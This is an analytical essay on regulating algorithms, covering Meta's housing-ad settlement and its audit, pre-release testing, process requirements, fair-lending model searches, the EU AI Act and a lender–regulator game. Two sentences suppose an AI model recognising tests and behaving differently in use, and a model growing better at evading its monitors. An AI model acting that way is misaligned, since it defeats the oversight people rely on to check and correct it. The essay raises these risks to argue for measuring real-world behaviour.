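In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil-rights group, and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from housing ads. The March 2019 settlement also changed Lookalike Audiences, a tool that lets an advertiser upload a list of people, such as its current customers, and finds similar users. Facebook agreed to stop the tool from using age, gender, zip code and several other profile details for housing, job and credit ads.

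In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) gave the original and modified tools the same lists of people, drawn from public voter records, and ran the same ad to the audiences each tool produced. When the list contained only women, the people who saw the ad were 96.1% women for the original tool and 91.2% for the modified one. When the list came from a single age bracket, the two tools' audiences were also almost equally lopsided.

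The researchers did not think Facebook had broken the settlement. The company had removed the inputs, but the tool could still use other information correlated with sex and age.

They also found a skew from a part of the system that the tool change did not affect. They ran one ad for artificial intelligence jobs and another for supermarket jobs, both aimed at the same audience, balanced by age and gender. Facebook's delivery software, which selects who in an audience sees an ad, showed the first mostly to young men and the second mostly to middle-aged women.

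#### The 2022 limits

The US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over housing ads in June 2022 and settled the case at the same time. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty according to the Justice Department's summary, and stopped using the modified audience tool for housing ads. The main remedy in the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to narrow the gap between the people who could have seen a housing ad and the people who did.

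The eligible audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Let *e*<sub>g</sub> be group *g*'s share of all the ad showings that this audience received in that period, and *d*<sub>g</sub> its share of the showings of the housing ad. The gap, which the settlement calls variance, is

gap = ½ × the sum over all groups of |*e*<sub>g</sub> − *d*<sub>g</sub>|.

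Take an invented ad.

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the eligible audience's ad showings | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Share of this ad's showings | 12% | 16% | 62% | 10% |
| Difference | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

The differences add up to 24 points, and the gap is half of that, or 12%. To close it, Meta would have to move 12% of the ad's showings from White users to Black and Hispanic users.

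Meta and the department agreed on the share of housing ads that must stay under a limit in each four-month period, so no individual ad has to. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks the figures. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for January to April 2024.

| Permitted gap | Ads shown at least 300 times: required | Reached | Ads shown more than 1,000 times: required | Reached |
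|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta met all eight targets, though only narrowly for race. It used its Variance Reduction System, which adjusts bids in the auctions that decide which ad a user sees. An ad's strength in an auction is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance that the user will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality. Once enough people have seen a housing ad, the system estimates their demographic makeup and raises or lowers later bids to bring it closer to that of the eligible audience, repeating this throughout the campaign. Meta could therefore keep a model that predicts clicks and correct for its effects afterwards, which a rule on training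 objectives might not have allowed.

#### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. The settlement bars any reviewer that either side had already hired in the case. The reviewer can ask Meta for more information, and a court decides the matter if Meta refuses.

Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data. The review found that Meta had drawn some samples of users that were too small and had left out some housing ads that advertisers had also labelled as job or credit ads, but neither fault was large enough to change the result. Guidehouse also found that the measured gap depended on how sure Meta had to be before assigning someone to a race from their surname and zip code.

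But *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Guidehouse had no privileged access to Meta's internal data and ran no ads of its own. Guidehouse had little means of confirming the totals and received no information about cost.

The consequences of failure were also mild. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain why and how it would improve. After two misses in a row, either side could start a dispute procedure, which might eventually lead to court.

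#### What the limits left out

Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one of each pair as a housing ad, which switches on the Variance Reduction System. They used half the pairs to measure race and half to measure sex, with a budget of $20 for each ad. The ads were for things other than housing, such as golf, a hair product and university courses, because Meta may reject a housing ad that lacks the label.

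The system evidently did what the settlement required. Without it, the racial gap exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the gap was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. The researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline from the ads that had gone through the system, so those ads may look closer to the baseline than they were. The change in who saw the ads does not depend on that estimate. For example, the share of the hair ad's showings that went to Black users fell from between 60% and 65% to about 44%.

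It also reduced the number of different users who saw an ad by 9.8% on average, and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair ad, both groups saw less of it. The settlement allowed this levelling down because it did not require Meta to maintain the total number of showings.

This weakens the usual argument for letting the firm choose its method. The drawbacks of Meta's method fell on advertisers and on people who never saw the ad, so Meta had little reason to look for a better one. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative they call budget-splitting, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost to advertisers than Meta's system. A second pass mark, for the number of people reached, would have given Meta a reason to look for a similar method.

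Another problem is that the limits apply to showings of an ad, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as evenly split. The settlement also bases its targets on past delivery, so if women make up half of an audience but have received only 40% of its recent ads, the target is 40%. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues for counting people instead of showings and for a baseline that does not depend on past delivery.

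Large and small ads also count equally. Imana and colleagues had no data on the size of housing ads, so they used about 33,000 political ads to estimate how much this could matter. The race target for ads shown more than 1,000 times lets 19% of ads exceed a 10% gap. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for an estimated 79% of all showings. Nobody has shown that Meta exempted large ads, but it could have done so and still passed the review. Separate targets for large and small ads would prevent this.

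The numerical limits cover sex and estimated race, but the Fair Housing Act also protects people on grounds such as disability, religion and having children. Black women could be under-served without breaching a limit if Black men and White women were over-served.

#### Job and credit ads, and the end of the term

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that the company voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads in October 2023. No agreed limits applied to these ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, between 55% and 60% of its showings went to Black users, much closer to the result without the system than to the result for housing. The test used one ad with three audiences for each label, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that the binding limits mattered more than the technology.

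The housing limits have lapsed, so Meta no longer has to meet the settlement's targets or submit to review under it, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* showed no early end to it as of November 2025.

It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. In August, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, recorded a Meta help page. The recorded text still covered housing ads but did not mention how Meta delivers them. Meta has not updated its account of the system since December 2023. Other researchers could check whether it still runs by repeating Imana and colleagues' experiment, which required only an ordinary advertiser's account and public voter records.

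### Whether a test predicts later behaviour

A pass mark for a finished product is useful only if the product keeps behaving as it did in the test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI, gives regulators no reason to expect this.

The argument starts from crash tests. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a collision at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h, where it decelerates less. One crash test therefore gives information about many other crashes. In drug trials, theories about how body weight and other traits affect a drug help researchers choose which patients to include. In both cases, a causal theory connects the test to later events.

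A neural network has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from them which features of a question produced the answer. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests from children. If every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing every request with that word. It could then tell a child who phrases the question differently how to build a bomb. A longer test would not solve the problem, because there might be another pattern that nobody noticed. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that people should approve the decisions of high-risk systems, and that companies should warn users of low-risk ones about failures they cannot rule out.

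The underspecification experiments, in which image classifiers with nearly identical test scores differed widely on altered photographs, support part of this.

But a regulator can often predict results without a causal theory. The failure rate in a random sample of real cases is a fair estimate of the overall rate, however the system works. Polls rely on this, and drug trials largely do too. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. IDx-DR's developers tested it on patients in primary-care clinics because such clinics would use it. Stanovsky and colleagues' toy passes because somebody wrote an unrepresentative list of requests. A large random sample of what children actually say to it would probably contain some dangerous requests without the word "help".

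Sampling has limits that a good causal theory might not have. An estimate from a sample holds only while new cases resemble the sampled ones, and it does not apply when people search for a phrase that defeats the system. Sampling is also poor at detecting rare disasters. These problems are much greater for a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything than for a model that reads one kind of photograph.

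Causal theories do not guarantee good predictions either. After the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, began testing collisions at the front corner on the driver's side, car makers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in this test and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one did as well as it had on the driver's side. Newton's laws apply to both sides of a car, but the manufacturers had designed for the side the institute tested.

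The objection is weakest against a standard for results in actual use. The Meta settlement required a count every four months of who had seen housing ads, rather than a test before release to predict who would see them. Human approval, which Stanovsky and colleagues prefer for high-risk systems, needs testing too, since the doctors who reviewed the care-management software's selections corrected little of its bias.

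A firm can also deliberately design a product to behave differently in tests than in use. US regulators tested diesel cars in laboratories, on a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from signs such as an unmoving steering wheel, and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers discovered the difference by driving cars with measuring equipment on board, and US regulators made the deception public in 2015. The European Union added road tests in 2017, but at first allowed new models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so measuring its behaviour in actual use is even more important.

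### Who sets the level

Even with a good measure, someone must choose the target. In Meta's case, the parties negotiated it in monthly meetings while the company built and tested its system. The settlement would have become void at the end of 2022 if they had not agreed. Targets such as 56.8% suggest that they started from what the system could achieve rather than from how much skew housing law should tolerate. That is understandable, since nobody had built such a system before, but the level stayed the same for the whole term. A regulator could instead start with an achievable target and raise it on a published timetable.

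Authorities also set different accuracy standards for the same task. Zweifel-Keegan's *Getting to 'yes' on safe social media for teens* compares the rules for software that checks whether a social media user is an adult. Meta's 2026 settlement with nearly all US state attorneys general requires the software, within a year, to mistake fewer than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and fewer than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. New York's regulations allow 2% for ages 14 and 15, 8% for age 16 and 15% for age 17. A Utah law that a court has blocked would require 95% accuracy overall.

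Whether software passes depends on what counts as an error as well as on the percentage limit. New York counts an inconclusive check as an error. The settlement excludes users who trick the software, while New York has a separate standard for detecting tricks. Suppose the software checks 1,000 users aged 14, mistakes 18 for adults and cannot decide about another 10. Its error rate is 1.8% if only the mistakes count, which would satisfy either limit. The rate rises to 2.8% if inconclusive checks also count, as they do in New York, and the software fails.

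The settlement also sets looser limits if Meta develops its own checking technology using a different method from those already on sale. This lets the company experiment, but it also allows more children to pass as adults in the meantime.

Officials often know too little to choose a performance level or to judge how firms meet it. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments decide which outcomes they require and license private companies to regulate AI developers. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies. The private regulator would choose its own methods, which could include inspections, software that monitors the developer's systems, or detailed design rules, and would lose its licence if it failed to deliver the required outcomes.

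The performance standard would therefore apply to the regulator. Guidehouse had a much narrower job at Meta, because it could check the company's figures but not require a different delivery system. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to make private regulators invest in better methods than a government agency could develop alone. A developer could also switch to a regulator that achieved the same outcome at lower cost.

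Developers might equally switch to whichever regulator scrutinizes them least. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later failed. The threat of losing their licences is meant to stop regulators from becoming lax, but it works only if the government can measure results independently of them.

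The government would also have to look at each developer. Suppose a private regulator oversees ten lenders of equal size, and the government allows a wrongful refusal rate of at most 5%. If nine lenders have a rate of 3% and the tenth has a rate of 20%, the average is 4.7%, and the regulator keeps its licence.

The proposal suits harms that happen often enough to be counted. A government could compare regulators' records on wrongful loan refusals within a year or two. If the harm is a disaster that might happen once in twenty years, a careless regulator will usually have the same record as a careful one and will probably cost less.

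## Process requirements

The broadest kind of process requirement, which scholars call management-based regulation, makes companies identify their own hazards, write plans to control them and follow the plans. Regulators in the United States, Britain and Norway use it for offshore oil platforms because the platforms differ too much for one list of safety rules to suit them all, and explosions are too rare for a regulator to judge each operator by its record. The EU has built much of its AI law around the same approach.

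### Leashes instead of guardrails

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum argue that governments should regulate AI through process requirements. They compare this approach to a leash, which lets a dog explore as long as somebody holds the other end. A guardrail works because its builders know where the road goes, but they argue that regulators cannot know AI's path in advance because the systems are too varied and developers keep changing them.

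Under this proposal, a developer would write a plan stating what a system is for and how it might fail, test the system, monitor it in use, and revise the plan when something goes wrong. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records. Legal requirements would be stricter for systems that could do more damage, so a film recommender might need no plan.

The proposal still gives the regulator a reason to look at the training objective. Coglianese and Crum suggest asking whether the firm's aims match the public's, and whether the loss function expresses those aims. A firm may have the wrong aims, or it may train the system on a poor measure of the right ones, as seems to have happened with the care-management software. The system may also learn to do something that neither the firm nor the regulator wanted.

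They also accept some fixed rules. A law could require a chatbot to offer a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm, and AI-assisted brakes could face the same test as any other brakes. They therefore disagree with supporters of fixed rules mostly about general-purpose models and harms that nobody has yet identified.

The weakness is that the firm writes its own plan. Suppose a lender promises to review its credit model whenever the gap in approval rates between two groups exceeds 30 percentage points, and the gap has never been above 20. The lender can follow this plan for years without changing anything. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may treat the process as a formality, and say that regulators or other outsiders will have to audit the firms.

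### Results in older industries

During the 1990s, 14 US states required manufacturers to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risks, without telling them what to install or how much to cut. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied these laws using data on just over 31,000 plants. Covered plants reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical. The data come from the plants' own reports to the government, but they are still some of the best evidence that requiring manufacturers to plan can change results.

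*The Impact of Pollution Prevention* (2015) found that the average project to reduce pollution at its source cut releases of the targeted chemicals by 9% to 16% in its first year. A planning law helps only if the plan leads to such a project.

The gains may not last. *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?* examined voluntary projects between 1991 and 2001 and found a substantial effect that disappeared within four or five years unless plants kept adopting new techniques. Firms that act voluntarily may differ from those the law compels, but the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) gives a similar warning about compulsory planning. Managers first consider problems they had ignored and solve the easy ones. After that, at least some firms treat planning as a paperwork exercise, which offshore workers call "pencil-whipping".

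Food safety has better measurements, because inspectors can test meat for bacteria. The share of samples from meat and poultry plants that tested positive for *Salmonella* fell, and the USDA Economic Research Service attributed about a third of the fall to process regulations and about two-thirds to steps that managers chose for themselves. These shares varied widely among plants. In about a quarter of plants, regulation accounted for at least half of the control over contamination, and in some it accounted for all of it. Process rules may matter most where managers would otherwise do little.

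Plans are also slower to inspect than equipment. The US offshore regulator has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and with a checklist they can often visit several in a day. According to the National Academies, a Canadian regulator can need nearly a year to audit one operator's management systems. The US agency made operators hire independent auditors, but then needed people who could judge those auditors. Small firms often prefer a checklist because they lack the staff to analyse their own risks. Some small firms moved hazardous chemicals off-site, sometimes into unsafe conditions, to stay below the quantity that required a plan.

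Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that these methods deserve wider use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Coglianese now wants them to be the mainstay of AI regulation. The two positions are compatible if AI regulators have worse alternatives than environmental regulators do. A pollution agency can measure what leaves a chimney and set a limit, but nobody can list all the harmful outputs a general-purpose model might produce. The argument is much weaker for credit or hiring models, because an auditor can count their decisions.

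### The search for less discriminatory alternatives

US lenders have decades of experience with one process requirement for statistical models. It grew out of disparate impact law, under which a case has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a neutral practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group, such as fewer approvals for Black applicants.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
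3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same need with a smaller disparity.

The third step assumes such an alternative might exist. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that one almost always exists for predictive models. Unless a model makes as few errors as the data allow, other models can match its accuracy but make errors about different people. For example, suppose two models assess 100 White and 100 Black applicants, and 60 in each group would repay.

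| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Defaults | Reliable applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Alternative | 51 | 49 | 10 | 30 |

Each model approves 100 loans and classifies 80% of applicants correctly, so the lender loses nothing by switching. Some applicants do lose, because the alternative refuses eight more White applicants who are reliable. It also refuses eight fewer reliable Black applicants, so its mistakes are no longer concentrated on one group.

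#### How a lender runs the search

The lender trains a set of candidate models, varying the inputs, the way missing data is filled in, or settings such as the model's complexity. It then measures how well each candidate predicts repayment and how large a gap in approval rates it produces. The lender discards candidates that predict much worse than the current model and, from those that remain, picks the one with the smallest gap. Most developers already train many versions to find the most accurate, so the extra work is mostly recording the approval gap for each.

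The result depends on how widely the lender searches for alternative models. The traditional method, called drop-one, removes one input at a time and retrains the model. With 20 inputs it produces 20 candidate models, although there are more than a million possible combinations of inputs. It also works poorly when the remaining inputs carry much the same information as the removed input.

Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than White ones. It then searched for alternative models by trying different combinations of inputs and changing the model's settings, and judged them by Upstart's own performance measure, allowing for uncertainty in that measure. Black and colleagues report that the search found models with less disparity and comparable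 performance, even though it did not explore other parts of the development process. They caution that a search may find only a small improvement, particularly if the original model makes few errors that a new one could redistribute.

#### Who has to search

Courts have disagreed about who must find the alternative. After the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971, some lower courts made employers prove that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court said the complaining party could show that there was one. Congress tried to settle the rules for employment in 1991. It told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before a decision that had made these cases harder to win, but the law on that date was unclear.

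How good the alternative has to be is also unsettled. Some courts have required it to be "equally effective", while some regulators have accepted a comparable one that costs a little more. A lender whose best alternative predicts defaults 1% less accurately might have to adopt it under the second standard but not the first.

Black and colleagues want the second step to include a reasonable search by the defendant for an equally good model with a smaller disparity, since the model in use is hardly "necessary" if such an alternative was easy to find. Unlike most rejected applicants, the lender has the data, money and expertise to train alternative models.

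*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could help applicants challenge a firm's large model. The plaintiff would train several small models (as few as seven may be enough) on a sample of the firm's data, and measure how much predictive performance they lose as the gap in approval rates shrinks. A formula then extends this trade-off to models as large as the firm's. If the firm's model does clearly worse than the formula predicts is achievable, a better alternative should exist. The plaintiff still needs some of the firm's data, though, and courts have rejected alternatives they considered speculative. A judge might reject this one for the same reason, since nobody has trained it.

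#### What lenders do in practice

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about fair lending work at US lenders. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team. These teams sort models by risk, look for inputs that might stand in for race or sex, and give the closest scrutiny to models that decide on approval or price. One interviewee who worked on insurance, where the rules are looser, saw no regular testing of this kind.

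Fear of inspection was the main reason. US financial regulators can routinely examine a lender even if no one has complained, and interviewees worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits. Employment law relies mainly on complaints from individuals, who may never learn that a model rejected them. The study is therefore good evidence that regular supervision makes firms do the work. It did not measure approval gaps, so it cannot show how much the work helped borrowers.

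Most of the firms relied on drop-one. A few trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Others would accept no loss of performance. One interviewee said that modellers treated a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful. Another pointed out that the same firms might let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as it aged before retraining it.

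The teams faced a legal obstacle too. The law also forbids treating people differently because of race, and many lenders take this to mean that model developers must not see racial data. At some firms, developers could not see the results of the disparity test, so they were told to change the model without knowing what was wrong with it. One bank gave its developers an automatic bias check but limited how often they could run it, in case they used the results to work out applicants' race. Black and colleagues think the lenders misread the law, but a cautious compliance officer has little reason to test that view in court.

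Even when a search finds an alternative model, business executives can decide that it costs too much. Several interviewees described memos written to justify the existing model to a regulator. One lawyer's firm often skipped the statistical test for models that used ordinary credit data because it was confident it could defend those models as common practice.

Many interviewees wanted the regulator to state an acceptable loss of performance. A number such as 1% would settle many arguments and make it harder for a firm to reject every alternative. But some firms had used the lack of detailed guidance to adopt better search methods than drop-one, and a regulator that had prescribed a method ten years ago would probably have prescribed drop-one. It would make more sense for the regulator to set the acceptable loss and let firms choose the search method.

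#### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. As a result, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" that had been part of its lending regulation since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a US consumer-law organisation. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments on the plan, most of them opposed, but adopted it as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

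The rule interprets the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the statute behind the regulation, as not covering disparate impact. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently held that it does. Congress has not changed the statute, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading. States can also bring their own cases, as Massachusetts did against Earnest.

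The practical change may still be large. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in its examinations before the rule took effect. The agency now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. If lenders searched for alternatives mainly because examiners asked to see the results, many will probably search less. Supervisors had wide discretion over what to ask for, so a new administration could have them stop asking well before it changed any rule.

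### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies process requirements to "high-risk" systems, including those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own names, have three central duties.

| Duty | What the provider must do | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks, including from misuse, reduce them, test the system and repeat this throughout its life | Which remaining risks are acceptable, and which measures and thresholds to use in tests |
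| Data governance (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | How much data on each group is sufficient |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reports, and say who is responsible | What the procedures contain |

Providers must also document what the system optimises for. For most uses outside biometrics, such as hiring, they check their own compliance before they put the system on the market.

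Coglianese and Crum describe the risk-management duty as a leash and the data duty as closer to a guardrail, because the data must have "appropriate" statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Calling the data duty a guardrail seems generous. For the 2% of patients in whom a disease looks unusual on a scan, a provider could argue that a 2% share of the cases in the data is representative. A doctor could reply that the model needs far more examples than that to learn what the disease looks like in these patients. The Act requires the provider to consider what share is appropriate but does not specify one.

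Technical standards are supposed to fill many of these gaps. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Duties for uses such as hiring and credit would start by December 2027 instead of August 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices would start by August 2028. EU legislators agreed on a postponement in May 2026.

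Flexible rules can therefore take as long to write as rigid ones. Legislators could pass the Act without deciding how representative data must be, but companies and inspectors need an answer before they can apply it, so standards committees have had to work one out. Companies that can spare staff for those committees have more influence over the answer than patients or job applicants do.

### Audits of controls

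Many new laws that require AI audits call for a review of an organization's processes rather than a measurement of what its AI system does. Two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, define a covered audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems. Under such a definition, an auditor could confirm that a lender has a fairness policy, trains its staff and investigates complaints, without counting how many reliable applicants the lender refuses.

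Much financial auditing consists of checking a company's internal controls. An accountant who confirms that two people must approve each large payment learns something useful about the risk of fraud, because accountants know from long experience which controls prevent it. They also check the accounts themselves. There is much less evidence about which internal controls make a chatbot safer, so an auditor who checks only the controls learns less about the product.

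New York's hiring law has nearly the opposite design. Its auditors measure selection rates but do not ask how the employer chose the software or whether the employer looked for a better option. If women's selection rate is half of men's, the New York audit will show the gap, and an audit of controls may show that nobody was responsible for investigating such a gap. A regulator that wants the gap to shrink needs to know both.

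California's SB 1119 requires risk assessments and child safety audits of companion chatbots, and it also sets product rules, including time limits for children. An auditor can test those limits even if the operator's risk assessment is poor. Connecticut and Virginia have passed similar laws.

Colorado's legislature went further towards management-based regulation in 2024. Its act required companies that use high-risk AI to run risk-management programmes, assess their systems' impact every year, and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before any company had to comply.

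At the federal level, the White House is relying on a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September. To implement it, the companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The order is awkward because the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors could spend that month learning how each company works, but a company could also pick a firm whose view of good controls matches what it already does.

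### Paperwork and harms that nobody can measure

A good deal of evidence supports the criticism that process requirements produce paperwork without protecting people. Some plants in the pollution studies lost interest once they had made the easy improvements, and some lenders wrote memos to defend models they had no intention of changing. The officials behind the UK's liver allocation score could have met a duty to consult patients and still kept the five-year limit that a patient group had warned them about.

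Supporters of process requirements reply that measuring outcomes also has gaps. Coglianese and Crum argue that where harms are hidden or hard to define, making firms look for them may be the only practical option. An auditor may have to wait years for enough cases of a rare disease to check a model's error rate. Before any hospital uses the model, and without any error statistics, the developer can ask specialists which forms of the disease it is likely to miss and check whether the training images include them.

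Regulators who rely on results may also focus on what is easy to count. The National Academies compare this to a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. On an offshore platform, reducing falls and cuts may do almost nothing to prevent an explosion, which can result from several small faults interacting. An AI developer could likewise reduce ordinary factual errors every month while its model got better at evading its monitors. A process requirement can at least make someone responsible for addressing that evasion.

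If nobody can measure a harm, it is also very hard to find out whether a required process prevents it. Firms usually had some safety procedures before the law required them, so the law's benefit, if any, comes only from the procedures it led them to add. An auditor who finds a complete set of documents cannot easily tell whether a developer has avoided disasters through good procedures or luck.

A regulator can narrow this gap by requiring firms to carry out their plans as well as write them, and by rejecting weak plans, as the British and Norwegian offshore regulators do before work begins. Those agencies have large expert staffs for fewer than 500 facilities. A lending regulator could ask for a list of all the candidate models, with each one's performance and approval gap, and retrain a few to check the figures, because such a list is much harder to fake than a memo.

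Regulators could also check firms' risk assessments against later events. Each assessment would name the harms the firm expects, the people most likely to suffer them and the signs that would reveal them. A year later, an outside auditor would compare that list with complaints, incidents and any outcomes measurable by then. A firm would not break the law just by failing to predict a harm, but it would have to explain why it missed the problem and what it would look for next time. If it kept missing harms that its competitors had foreseen, the regulator would have good reason to inspect it more closely.

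## Comparing the regimes when the regulator knows less than the firm

Inspecting a firm costs money, so a regulator needs to know what inspection would add over banning a risky practice or fining firms after bad outcomes. Gillis and colleagues compare these options in a small game where a lender gets a forecast of the economy from its training data.

### A game between a lender and its regulator

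The lender can adopt a risky policy of lending to many people or a conservative policy of lending only to very safe borrowers. The regulator's payoff, in arbitrary units, represents the public interest. It is high when more people get loans they can repay and negative when borrowers default in a bad economy.

| Policy | Lender's profit, good economy | Lender's profit, bad economy | Regulator's payoff, good economy | Regulator's payoff, bad economy |
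|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The forecast is optimistic three-quarters of the time, and the economy does well in two-thirds of those cases. The forecast is pessimistic the remaining quarter of the time, and the economy then always does badly.

After an optimistic forecast, the risky policy gives the regulator an average of ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × (−1) = 3, compared with 2 for the conservative policy, so both the regulator and the lender prefer the risky policy. After a pessimistic forecast, the regulator prefers the conservative policy, but the lender still earns more from the risky one. The regulator can base a rule on the forecast only by inspecting the lender, at a cost of *c*.

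| Regime | What the lender does | Regulator's average payoff | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky policy before training | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harsh penalty for a bad outcome | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspection before deployment | Follows the forecast | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | Follows the forecast | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

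The harsh penalty cuts the lender's profit to −6 if it chooses the risky policy and the economy is bad. After an optimistic forecast, the risky policy would earn ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × (−6) = 2 on average, and the conservative policy earns 3. The lender therefore chooses the conservative policy even when the regulator would like it to lend more.

Inspection before deployment is better than a ban if it costs less than 0.75. Inspecting only after a bad outcome is cheaper, because a bad outcome occurs only when an optimistic forecast turns out to be wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. This regime is therefore better than a ban if an inspection costs less than 3. It deters lenders from ignoring pessimistic forecasts because a lender that did so would certainly face an inspection and the same harsh penalty.

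Under that last regime, if every lender obeys, every inspection finds an honest lender that had bad luck. A regulator short of money would be tempted to stop inspecting, and lenders would then have no reason to obey. The game avoids this problem by assuming that the regulator always keeps its word.

### How much depends on the penalty

A milder penalty does as well as a free inspection. Suppose a bad outcome cuts the lender's profit to 0 instead of −6. After an optimistic forecast, the risky policy earns ⅔ × 6 = 4 on average, more than the conservative policy's 3. After a pessimistic forecast, it earns 0, less than the conservative policy's 1. So the lender follows the forecast. The regulator gets 2.75 without inspecting anyone, and the lender gets 3.25.

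Any penalty that cuts profit to between −3 and 1 has the same effect on the lender's choices. If the penalty is harsher, the lender never takes a risk, and if it is milder, the lender always does. Either mistake brings the regulator back to 2. To find the right range, the regulator has to know the lender's profits and how reliable its forecasts are, the kind of information that firms usually have and regulators lack.

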